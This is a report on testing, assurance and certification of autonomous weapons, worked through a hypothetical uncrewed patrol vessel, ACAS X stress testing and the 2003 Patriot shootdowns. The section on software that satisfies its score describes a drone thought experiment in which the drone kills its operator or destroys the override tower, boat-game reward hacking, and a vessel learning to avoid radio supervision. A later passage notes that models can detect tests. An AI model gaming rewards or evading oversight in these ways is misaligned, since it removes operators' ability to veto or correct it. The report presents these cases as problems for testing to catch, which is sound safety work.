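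*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning program that tries to make the system under test fail in simulation. At each step, the program chooses the chance events, such as a gust of wind or another craft's turn. It earns a bonus if the run ends in failure. If the run ends safely, it loses more points the further the run was from failure. Each step also adds the logarithm of the probability of the chosen events to the program's score. These logarithms are negative, so less likely events lower the score more. The program doesn't need access to the system's internal workings, so testers can use it on software whose code they don't have.

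Suppose the patrol vessel attacks a ferry in two simulated runs. In the first, three slightly unlucky events occur with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, whose natural logarithms add up to about −6.2. In the second, the ferry makes one bizarre turn with a probability of 0.0001, whose natural logarithm is about −9.2. The program ranks the first run higher because it is 20 times as likely (0.002 against 0.0001).

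Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random sampling with the same computing time found none.

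Several of these near-collisions depended on timing a human tester might not have thought of. Pilots in the simulation took five seconds to react to a first instruction. If the two aircraft crossed in altitude during those seconds, the pilot who had been told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft.

The program was searching for near-collisions, so the 18% is not a failure rate. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1 in 5,700 in a set of almost 6 million simulated encounters that nobody had steered towards failure. The other 82 encounters don't count as passes either, because the search may have missed a near-collision in some of them.

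The method can also compare two systems by searching for events that make one fail and not the other. Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with its predecessor across 2,700 encounters and found 28 paths to a near-collision that only the predecessor avoided, and 39 that only ACAS X avoided. A navy could use the same comparison after a software update to look for weaknesses that the old version didn't have.

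A newer experiment, reported in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the case of the patrol vessel. A learning program steered two ships towards a third that had automatic collision avoidance. Each attacking ship could change course up to five times. After training, the program caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When the researchers changed the avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard, the same program succeeded in only 19. After further training against both versions, it succeeded in 55.

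The recovery to 55 suggests that the score fell from 68 to 19 mostly because the attacker had trained only against the old version. A developer could have presented that fall as a large gain in safety. A test team therefore has to retrain its search after each change to the planner, and in this experiment a training run generally took more than five days on 64 processor cores. The choice of learning method also mattered. Two other programs scored 58 and 54, and the weaker of them found a collision that the best one missed.

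The easy cases from such a search have to stay in the test set along with the hardest ones, because a vessel's planner may choose a sensible action in a tight spot and a poor one when it has more room. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that passing the hardest cases generally does not mean a self-driving car will pass easier ones, although that assumption is common in hardware testing.

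### Red teams and deliberate failures

A red team, a group of people whose job is to make the system fail, can think of moves that a search program would miss because its simulator doesn't offer them. An enemy may try to make one thing look like another, hide what the sensors are meant to detect, or feed the vessel misleading information. The Department of Defense recommends testing against simulated adversaries before fielding and using dedicated red teams afterwards. It concedes that their assumptions about the enemy may be wrong.

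The red team should be independent of the developer, whose staff share the same assumptions and may have reasons to stop early. It should attack again after each repair, since a repair can introduce a new weakness. It should also report how many hours it spent and what it was allowed to know about the vessel, because a finding of "no successful attacks" means little if the team had two days and no access to the software.

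The team can also use its record of failures to decide when to stop testing. If it has caused 40 failures, and 12 of them are each of a kind it has seen only once, a rule devised by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind at about 12/40, or 30%, so the team should continue. With only one such failure in 40, the estimate would be 2.5%. The rule applies only if future failures arise under the same range of conditions as past ones, and an enemy who adapts changes those conditions.

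Testers can also break parts of the vessel on purpose. A component can go silent, send noise, send its data late, or send data that look right but are wrong. If the vessel has 12 components that can each fail in these four ways, there are 48 single failures and 1,056 pairs of failures in different components. The 500 fast simulators from the earlier example could run a full patrol for every pair in about an hour, and the team could repeat a sample at sea. In each run, testers check that the vessel detects the failure, logs it and switches to a safe fallback. Wrong data that look right are probably the hardest to handle, because nothing signals that a component has failed.

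### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Testers cannot supply objects that do not exist yet, so the vessel also needs a way to detect unfamiliar objects at sea. A detector scores each input for how unusual it is and flags those above a threshold. The simplest kind flags a contact if the recogniser gives no class a high probability. Another kind measures how far the contact is from the training examples, using the list of numbers that the recogniser computes to represent each image. A third compares several separately trained recognisers and flags contacts that they classify differently.

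Low confidence alone is a poor sign that an object is unfamiliar. A recogniser trained to recognise five classes of ship usually has to divide 100% of its confidence among those five, even when the image shows an oil rig. Detectors that estimate how probable an image is can fail too. In 2018, DeepMind researchers trained models of this kind on small photographs of animals, ships and other vehicles, and the models then rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the photographs. The Department of Defense recommends watching for anomalies during operation, but its guidebook gives no figures for how reliably detectors find them.

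Suppose a patrol meets 200 contacts, two of them unfamiliar. A detector catches 95% of unfamiliar contacts and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. It flags 0.1 × 198, or about 20, familiar contacts, so if the vessel halts at every flag, it stops about 20 times a patrol without cause. It misses 0.05 × 2, or 0.1, unfamiliar contacts per patrol, which is one every ten patrols. Raising the threshold reduces unnecessary stops but misses more unfamiliar contacts. The second and third rows below use invented rates for the same detector.

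| Unfamiliar contacts caught | Familiar contacts wrongly flagged | Needless halts per patrol | Unfamiliar contacts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | About 20 | 1 every ten patrols |
| 80% | 2% | About 4 | 4 every ten patrols |
| 50% | 0.2% | About 0.4 | 10 every ten patrols |

If each halt lasts half an hour, the most sensitive setting stops the patrol for about 10 of its 48 hours. It would be better to lock the weapons against the flagged contact and let the patrol continue. The detector would then also block attacks on about 10% of permitted targets, a third of the 30% that the requirements allow the vessel to miss.

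The vessel attacks a missed stranger only if the recogniser also misclassifies it as the permitted class. If the recogniser does this for 1 in 100 missed strangers, and nothing else prevents the attack, then at 0.1 missed strangers per patrol the vessel attacks one on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of patrols, or 1 in 1,000. That would use up its whole allowance for unintended engagements.

The 95% figure is uncertain. Testers would have to measure it on withheld types, and if the detector catches 19 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 99.9%. At 75%, the vessel would miss a stranger every two patrols.

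A detector that examines one contact at a time can also miss an unfamiliar situation. If twenty ferries leave port together at night to evacuate a city, each may look ordinary on its own. To flag the evacuation, the vessel would have to check its whole world model for unusual patterns.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

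John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is much more to confuse it. Early studies found the mode too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step.

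Tests and exercises had revealed important weaknesses before 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Hawley writes that operational tests after 1991 had also produced some of the same kinds of incident.

The Board considered a design for automatic operation appropriate for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of the war Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. With about 60 units deployed, the Board estimated that they could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times. An error with a one-in-a-million chance per sighting would happen twice on average in 2 million sightings. Testers would have needed about 3 million sightings without an error to rule out that rate.

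On the night of 22 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. The Register (2004) reported that British investigators linked the loss to a failure of the aircraft's identification system. The investigators also said the US troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

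Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby, so that nobody could fire without checking again. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. Hawley recounts that an officer told the units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible launch. The units were still in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready caused it to fire. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot died. The precaution introduced after the first accident had created a new combination of settings, and the officer either did not know or did not remember what it would do.

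Training had also narrowed. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had deteriorated.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. The Army added checks to the firing process and taught crews to question the system's identifications, but did not lengthen training substantially. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, sharing information better between air defence systems, giving operators more control and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft.

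Most of this was foreseeable. Hawley had warned about automatic operation in a 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. A test team should list the known but unfixed weaknesses and test them in combination before it looks for exotic conditions.

### Software that satisfies its score

In June 2023 the Guardian reported that a simulated US Air Force drone had killed its operator. A day later the Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Colonel Tucker Hamilton, its chief of AI test and operations, said he had described a thought experiment. The story is therefore not evidence about any real drone. In Hamilton's scenario, a drone earned points for destroying air defences. When the operator vetoed some attacks, the drone killed the operator. When its instructions ruled that out, it destroyed the tower that let the operator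 override it.

Wood argues that even if the story were true, it would have been no reason to abandon the technology, because testers run simulations to find such behaviour, and developers who expect punishment for failures will hide them. This is reasonable, but testers can see the behaviour only if their simulator allows it. In a simulator where nothing can harm the operator or the tower, the same drone would have appeared to follow orders.

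Software can earn a high score without serving its intended purpose. In 2016, OpenAI trained software to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. Although it kept crashing and catching fire, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

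Sitorus and colleagues had to guard against a similar problem in their own test tool. A program rewarded only for collisions could make its ships swerve abruptly into the other vessel, which would reveal little about collision avoidance in real traffic, so they designed the reward to discourage sudden changes of course.

The patrol vessel could learn to avoid its operators' supervision without attacking them. Suppose its training score gives 100 points per engagement, and operators veto half of its proposed engagements when the radio works but can't veto any when it fails. A proposed engagement then earns 50 points on average within radio range and 100 outside it. A policy trained on that score may learn to patrol where the radio fails, although nobody told it to avoid supervision.

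Testers can look for such behaviour by adding a possible shortcut to the simulator, such as an area without radio contact, and comparing the vessel's routes with and without it. They also need a measure, not used in training, of how well the vessel achieves the mission's purpose. If a run scores very high but does poorly on that measure, the software has probably found a shortcut.

### Emergent behaviour in groups

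Emergent behaviour arises from interactions between systems and does not appear in any one of them alone. Haugh and colleagues note that the US directive on autonomous weapons specifically warns against such behaviour, and they consider methods for analysing it central to making such systems dependable.

Lee and colleagues found an example in their experiment's three-aircraft encounters. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, with messages that settle which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In some of these encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so they all followed the same instruction and kept closing without gaining vertical separation. No test with two aircraft could have revealed this. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

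Those aircraft had simulated pilots who followed advice, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about weapons. Coordination between weapons could also fail if they count the same evidence more than once. Suppose two patrol vessels start with even odds that a contact is a permitted warship, and a blurred image raises each one's odds to 3 to 2, or 60%. If each treats every report from the other as new evidence, each report multiplies its odds by 1.5. After 11 reports the odds are about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, which is above the 99% needed to fire, although neither camera has recorded anything new. Labelling each piece of evidence with its origin and counting it once would prevent this.

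A group of vessels also has many more interactions to test. Three vessels form three pairs and one group of three, while 20 vessels form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If the vessels are identical, many of these groups are equivalent, but their positions, damage and radio links still differ. Testers should run the largest group that the navy plans to use, because good results with three vessels may not hold for 20. Interactions with another navy's uncrewed vessels are even harder to test, because testers may have no copy of the software and its owner can change it without notice.

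### Whether narrow limits make the unforeseen tolerable

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that testing cannot eliminate behaviour that nobody foresaw. The Department of Defense accepts much of the premise. According to its guidebook, complex uses often make complete testing impossible before deployment, and many failures with serious consequences are very rare. Withheld conditions, searches and red teams all reduce the number of surprises, but none can show that no others remain.

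The usual reply is that a commander can make the remaining risk tolerable by limiting where, when and against what the weapon operates. The arithmetic partly supports this. If 1% of contacts are unfamiliar and the detector misses 5% of those, then at 200 contacts per patrol it will miss one every ten patrols on average. In a closed area with five contacts per patrol, it will miss one every 400 patrols. Shorter patrols make misses rarer still, and a simple monitor can enforce the area's boundary whatever the planner does inside it.

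But limits of this kind make surprises less frequent without improving how the vessel handles them. They also work only if people keep to them, and forces readily find new uses for a weapon that works, as they did with the GBU-12. Patriot had a narrow main task and operators who could intervene, and it still shot down friendly aircraft. The stricter limits that followed coincided with an end to Patriot launches in that war. However, Hawley notes that no more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how much those limits would have weakened the defence.

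The reply is therefore most convincing when the area is almost empty and the commander knows who may enter it. It is much weaker in a busy strait, where even a short patrol meets many unfamiliar ships. It also assumes that unfamiliar ships remain near 1% of contacts, but an enemy who learns that the vessel handles them badly can send more.

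## Arguing from test results to behaviour in service

The patrol vessel's test team now has a proof about the firing rule, results from thousands of simulated patrols and a few dozen patrols at sea, and a list of weaknesses its red team found. A commander needs to know how the vessel will behave next month, in different water and with whatever software it then carries, and none of this evidence shows that directly. An assurance case sets out the argument from the test results to a conclusion about its behaviour in service.

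An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. Richard and colleagues worry most about cases with clear claims and plenty of evidence but no sound argument connecting them, because these look like assurance. Every test result comes from one version of a vessel, in certain conditions, at a limited number of points. It supports a claim about behaviour in service only as far as the fielded vessel and its surroundings match those in the test.

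Teams can start from the template arguments in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), which cover systems that include machine learning. It was written for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, and the Department of Defense's guidebook reproduces one of the paper's diagrams.

### A short case for the patrol vessel

The top claim could read: "On patrols with at most 200 contacts, in an area the commander has checked for neutral ships of the named class, at most 1 patrol in 1,000 includes an unintended engagement." Four narrower claims support it.

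| Narrower claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The vessel releases a weapon only when it believes that every condition for attack holds. | A formal proof, and tests of the monitor | The fielded code differs from the code that engineers verified. |
| A wrong belief leads to an attack for at most 1 contact in 400,000. | Contacts at sea, staged mistakes and simulated patrols | The second look repeats the first mistake. |
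| When a part fails or a contact is unfamiliar, the vessel almost always holds fire. | Deliberate failures, and ship types withheld from training | A failed part sends wrong data that look right. |
| The vessel and its surroundings in service match those in the tests. | Software records, traffic surveys and the commander's check | An enemy changes its behaviour, or a new ferry route opens. |

The Department of Defense calls the entries in the last column "defeaters" and wants the case to list them and answer each one.

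At 200 contacts per patrol, 1 wrong attack in 400,000 contacts means 1 wrong attack in 2,000 patrols. That uses half the allowance and leaves the rest for failed parts and unfamiliar ships. The designers could meet this limit with a classifier that misidentifies 1 contact in 4,000 and further checks that stop 99 in 100 of its mistakes.

The team can test the classifier at sea. By the zero-failure formula, the classifier must handle about 12,000 contacts without an error, which would take 60 patrols. But to show that the checks stop 99% of mistakes, the team must see them stop 299 mistakes in a row. A classifier this good would take nearly 6,000 patrols to make that many, so splitting the top claim into parts has not removed the need for decades of trials.

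The team therefore has to stage mistakes, for example by altering recorded images until the classifier misidentifies them, and then argue that staged mistakes resemble natural ones. This argument is the weakest part of the case. If the checks stop 99% of staged mistakes but only 90% of natural ones, the classifier's mistakes will cause wrong attacks on 1 patrol in 200, not the 1 in 2,000 that the staged tests implied.

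The case also has no simple overall confidence figure. If the team has 95% confidence in the classifier's limit and 95% in the checks' limit, then without further assumptions it can claim only 90% confidence that both hold. The Department of Defense concedes that confidence in a whole case is hard to judge, and that large cases take a lot of work to write and maintain.

### Eight assumptions about the thing under test

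In their August 2026 study of agents in command and control, Richard and colleagues examined the argument that links ordinary test results to behaviour in service. They screened 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and asked what each one assumes about the system under test. They kept eight of these assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

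The agents in the study are mostly built on language models, keep memories and delegate work, so the last column below is this report's own judgement of how far each point applies to a weapon's planner.

| Assumption | How agents weaken it | Does this apply to a weapon's planner? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one. | Agents invent sequences of actions as they run. | Yes, for any planner |
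| Testers know the inputs in advance. | Agents choose their sources, and text they retrieve can act as an instruction. | Partly. A planner chooses where to look, but only a language model can take orders from stray text. |
| The list of connected tools and systems is fixed. | Agents can gain tools and helpers after approval. | Only if the weapon can add sensors or partners |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process. | Small variations build up from step to step. | Mainly for language models and planners that choose at random |
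| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change. | Memory changes behaviour without any update. | Only if the weapon keeps memories or learns, though its surroundings can still change |
| The goal stays fixed during the test. | Agents reorder and reinterpret their goals. | Partly. A planner re-ranks goals, but a symbolic one can log why. |
| Results for parts predict the behaviour of the whole. | Agents pass each other free-form text. | Yes, though fixed message formats make it less severe |
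| An operator can understand the system and stop it in time. | Agents work fast and change during use. | Yes, if anybody is supervising |

One of the study's scenarios shows why sorting behaviour into classes can fail. An agent proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who classes both as "reassignment" and samples only one may miss the dangerous proposal. Similarly, "approach the contact" covers both a harmless look at a trawler and a course that puts a ferry behind the target.

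The problems with memory are easier to avoid in a weapon. In another scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a fleet and passes it from one watch to the next, mixing its own guesses with the observations without marking which are which. The software records still show an unchanged system. The patrol vessel avoids this by starting each patrol with a fresh world model, but it loses some usefulness because it has to relearn where the fishing fleet works. A fixed list of sensors and fixed message formats would protect two more assumptions.

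Richard and colleagues predicted these weaknesses from the properties of agents and the descriptions of the methods, without running experiments. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

### The claims that remain possible

Richard and colleagues find that the public record cannot support a broad claim about how a whole agent system will behave. They think four kinds of narrower claim could be supported if the methods for testing them mature.

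- **A bounded mission.** The agent can do one named job in stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already declare the roads, weather and speeds their cars can handle, but an enemy has no reason to stay within declared conditions.
- **Correctness along the whole run.** Testers can recognise an unsafe step even when the final result looks acceptable.
- **Rules that software can enforce.** A checker blocks certain actions unless they satisfy a written rule. Where the agent's behaviour is random, developers may be able to promise only that it complies with at least a stated probability.
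- **A measured range of variation.** Testers repeat the same task from the same starting memory, so that they can later distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

The last of these matters more than it may seem to. Richard and colleagues cite a paper in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

All four suit the patrol vessel, whose marked area, log checks and monitor already correspond to the first three. The fourth is less important for a symbolic planner than for a language model. Some language models can also recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in trials may be evidence only of how they behave when they detect a test.

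The study's conclusions about groups are more pessimistic. It cites an experiment in which two models each gave unsafe output less than 3% of the time when an attacker worked on them separately, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment tested deliberate misuse, so its figures do not apply to a group of patrol vessels, but a navy that adds a new type of vessel to an approved group should test the group again.

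### Retesting after an update

The assurance case covers one version of the vessel. Section 3 of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires appropriate verification and testing of any change made after initial operational testing, the main operational trial before a weapon enters service. This is to ensure that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and they must identify any new operating states.

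The Pentagon's director of operational testing can then order separate tests for each new or revised operating state. The director may also require new operational testing of the whole system if there are changes to the state transition matrix, which records how the system can move from one state to another. For the patrol vessel, the matrix could look like this:

| From | To searching | To tracking | To engaging | To returning |
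|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Engaging | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Returning | No | No | No | – |

An update that let the vessel go straight from searching to engaging would change one "no" to "yes". It would also remove the stage in which the vessel identifies its target, which would be an obvious reason to retest the whole vessel.

A less visible update might change how the vessel weighs speed against certainty. Suppose the planner scores each plan at 1,000 points times the chance that its final decision about a contact is right, minus one point for each minute of delay. At 99.2% certainty, attacking now scores 992. A second look takes five minutes and raises the chance to 99.8%, which scores 998 − 5 = 993, so the vessel looks again. If the update raises the deduction to two points per minute, the second look scores 998 − 10 =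 988, and the vessel attacks at once.

Both versions meet the 99% minimum, but the new one is more dangerous. If it skips the second look for 1 in 10 mistaken identifications, and nothing else stops those, about 11 in every 100 mistakes lead to an attack, up from 1. Mistaken identifications then cause a wrong attack on about 1 patrol in 180, up from 1 in 2,000.

This update adds no operating state and leaves the matrix unchanged, so a team that checked only for new states or matrix changes would find nothing to retest. "Tracking" is arguably a revised state, because the vessel now leaves it under different conditions, but the directive doesn't define "revised". A sensible reading would include any change to when the vessel moves from tracking to engaging.

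| Earlier evidence | What remains of it after the update |
|---|---|
| Proof of the firing rule | It survives once engineers rerun the check on the new code. |
| Tests of the monitor and emergency stop | They survive if that software is separate and unchanged, though a short repeat is wise. |
| Measurements of the sensors, hull and engine | They survive. |
| The classifier's error rate | It survives at each distance, but the vessel now decides from more distant images, so the average changes. |
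| The share of mistakes that the checks stop | It does not survive. |
| Simulated patrols | They do not survive, but the team can rerun them in hours. |
| Patrols at sea | They survive only where the new version would have made the same choices. |

The team can work out the last row from its logs by giving the new planner the recorded contents of the old planner's world model. Suppose the new planner makes the same choice at every decision on 25 of 30 patrols. If the planner makes no random choices, those patrols would have gone the same way under either version. On the other five, the record is useful only up to the first choice that differs.

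However, the team cannot count the 25 patrols as clean for the new version. The two versions differ where the new one hurries, so the five lost patrols are the ones that would have tested the change.

The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, which keeps safety-critical software separate so that changes elsewhere need only limited tests. This works well for changes such as a new format for maintenance reports. It would work badly if somebody classed the penalty for delay as a minor setting because it is a single number.

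Richard and colleagues mention another option, from medical device regulation, in which a maker gets advance approval for a limited range of future changes. A navy could approve any penalty between 0.5 and 1.5 points per minute. The team would have to simulate many values in that range, not just the two ends, because a planner's choices can change abruptly within it.

### Weapons that learn in service

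A weapon that learns in service changes its own software without an update. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016) says that the same inputs can therefore produce different behaviour over time, which makes comprehensive testing impractical or impossible. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense calls test results for such a system a snapshot and says that the problem is not yet widespread.

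It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross a brown field. A system can also forget rare situations because it practises only on common ones. The patrol vessel would be especially prone to this. Ten patrols provide 2,000 contacts, of which only about two would be permitted targets if the rate is 1 in 1,000. Nobody at sea tells the vessel which of its identifications were right.

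The military argument for learning is that an enemy can study a weapon that always responds in the same way. The Department of Defense thinks trustworthy learning systems could have a significant advantage over such a weapon. But the vessel can gain much of that advantage without learning during a patrol. After it returns, engineers can use its recordings to retrain the software, then test it and release it as an ordinary update. Another option is to freeze the parts that decide and act and let only a limited part adapt, such as the estimate of where ships are likely to be. The vessel might then search the wrong water, but its rules for attacking would stay as tested.

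### Expiry dates and monitoring

Test evidence can expire even if the software does not change. Richard and colleagues want every uncertainty that testing cannot remove to have a named owner and conditions under which the evidence expires.

Different events make different evidence out of date. A traffic survey may remain valid until the fishing season changes. Results about how enemy ships respond may become outdated after the vessel's first attack, when the enemy has seen it work. Engine measurements may remain valid until the next overhaul. A fixed expiry date is still useful, because people may fail to notice the event that matters. The navy should decide beforehand what happens on that date. For example, the vessel could lose permission to attack but continue to search and report until the team renews the evidence. Without such a rule, a busy navy would probably extend the date.

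Monitoring after fielding can reveal that test evidence has stopped being valid sooner than expected. The directive requires the service that owns the weapon to watch for changes in the weapon's design or operating environment that call for more testing. The Department of Defense's guidebook adds regular trials in realistic scenarios, operational logs and user reports, and warns that this work can disrupt operations and create security risks.

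Counting unintended engagements is a poor way to monitor a weapon in service because they are rare. Suppose a navy has 20 patrol vessels that each make 50 patrols a year, and the classifier's error rate doubles because a new kind of trawler has appeared. Over 200 patrols, or about ten weeks, the expected number of wrong attacks caused by classifier errors rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which is too small a change to detect. The expected number of mistaken identifications, including those that the checks stop, rises from 10 to 20. An alarm that sounds at 16 mistaken identifications would catch the change about 84% of the time. If the error rate had not changed, it would sound about 5% of the time.

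That calculation assumes that somebody establishes what each contact really was. This is feasible for merchant ships that broadcast their positions, but much harder in wartime. Logs can also go missing in the worst cases, because a vessel's log is lost when it sinks. A munition that destroys itself in its attack leaves no record unless it transmits one first.

Some automatic monitors keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour, so they can miss a slow decline. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed reference. This can be an unchanged copy of the approved system, run on a sample of the fielded system's inputs so that testers can compare the two. For the patrol vessel, the comparison would reveal corrupted or unrecorded software changes, but not the mistake about the new trawler, because both copies would make it.

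### Certification task by task

Permission to use a weapon can be partial. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, proposes that a certifying authority license a system for use within limits that testing has identified, and widen the licence as evidence accumulates. Tate compares this to driving licences, since a car licence does not cover motorcycles or large trucks. Some system licences might apply only to a particular combination of machine and trained operator.

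The patrol vessel's licence could grow in four steps.

1. It searches and reports.
2. It tracks ships and proposes attacks, and an operator approves or rejects each one.
3. It attacks without approval in nearly empty water, while an operator can stop it.
4. It attacks without a radio link or in busier water.

At the second step, the vessel can run its complete planner with its weapons locked until an operator agrees. The fleet of 20 would complete 2,995 such patrols in real traffic in about three years, compared with 16 years for one vessel. Those patrols would not all be independent, because the vessels share blind spots.

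An operator's approval is also ambiguous evidence, because approval rates rise both when the system improves and when operators stop checking. Testers could insert a few proposals they know are wrong and count how many the operators reject. Enemy ships may also behave differently towards a vessel that has never fired on its own than towards one that has.

In Tate's account of this approach, testers would count successes and also use cognitive instrumentation to check why the system acted as it did. A system that consistently acted for the right reasons would then deserve some confidence in untested situations. This is plausible for a symbolic planner with good logs, but much less so for a learned policy whose reasons nobody can read.

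The 2023 ethics article *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* supports a similar approach and quotes a comparison with medical residents, who gradually take on riskier work with less supervision. The Department of Defense likes that an authority can withhold certification for tasks with too little evidence. Tasks also interact, so the team has to test each new task together with the ones before it. For example, a vessel that searches for and identifies ships well may still give its firing software an outdated position.

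### Weekly updates and slow tests

Commercial software companies can release updates every week, and armed forces have good reasons to want the same. A known fault left in service can kill people while testers work, and an enemy who finds a weakness will use it until somebody removes it. Before fielding, the directive requires evidence that developers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

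The Department of Defense's answer is continuous testing, in which one team tests throughout development and service, and automated checks run on every change. For the patrol vessel, much of this testing could take less than a day, because the proof checker can run overnight and the 2,995 simulated patrols take about three hours.

Patrols at sea do not get any faster, so with weekly updates the fleet of 20 completes about 20 patrols with each version. Twenty patrols without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Frequent updates also create more chances to make a mistake. If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that the quick tests miss, a year of weekly updates has about a 65% chance of introducing at least one.

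Rivalry between states can further encourage them to put speed ahead of testing. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* describes a security dilemma, in which one state's investment makes others feel less safe, so they hurry their own weapons into service without enough testing. Software makes this worse because outsiders cannot see what it can do.

Whether a quick repair is worth the risk depends on how good the quick tests are. Suppose a known fault causes an unintended engagement on 1 patrol in 200, and a full retest of the repair takes four weeks, during which the fleet makes 80 patrols. Keeping the old version for those four weeks gives an expected 80/200, or 0.4, unintended engagements. Suppose an immediate repair removes the fault but has a 5% chance of introducing another that the quick tests miss and that causes an unintended engagement on 1 patrol in 20. The expected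 number is then 0.05 × 80/20, or 0.2, so the quick repair is better. If the chance of a new fault is 20%, the expected number is 0.8 and waiting is better.

The navy can also lock the weapons, or forbid attacks in the conditions that trigger the fault, until the full tests are complete. This makes the vessel less useful for four weeks, which may be acceptable in peacetime but not under attack. It therefore makes sense to release an update within hours if it only narrows what the vessel may attack, and to wait for the slow tests if it lets the vessel attack sooner, in more places or on weaker evidence. Even a restriction needs a quick test in combination with the vessel's other settings. The order to keep Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 was also a restriction, and it helped to cause the second shootdown.

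## Legal review, approval and independent scrutiny

An assurance case has no effect until someone with authority accepts it. In the United States, three senior officials would decide whether the navy may field the patrol vessel, and lawyers would decide whether it is a lawful weapon. Both groups depend on testers for facts they can't establish themselves. Since 2025, the Pentagon has cut back the office that checks the testers' work.

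### Which weapons need senior review

Under its 2023 directive, the Department of Defense reviews an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development (when engineers turn an early design into a complete one) and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

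Four kinds of weapon skip these reviews and go through ordinary procurement.

| Exempt weapons | Does the exemption cover the patrol vessel? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | No, because its commander chooses a class of warship, not particular ships |
| Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment | No, because the vessel has no crew and goes looking for targets |
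| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that target only equipment | Only for a gun that protects the vessel itself |
| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |

Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the second exemption, since it defends bases against missiles and an operator can stop it. Its shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 suggest that a defensive purpose is a weak reason for less scrutiny. A better reason is that many defensive weapons have been in service for decades, but the exemption also covers new ones.

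Because the exemptions depend on intended use, a programme could try to avoid review by describing its weapon as semi-autonomous. The directive makes this harder. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review, the programme has to document why it claims an exemption, and commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon in any other way. A new version of an approved weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those of the old one. The directive doesn't define that word, so a change to a single number, such as the patrol vessel's penalty for delay, could easily escape review.

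Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that a working group puts "the paper package together" for review, but the same senior officials as before make the decision. The public can't judge how strict those officials are. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked, the Pentagon declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### What the officials check

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
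|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. | Demonstrations have shown that they can do so with the real controls, training and doctrine. |
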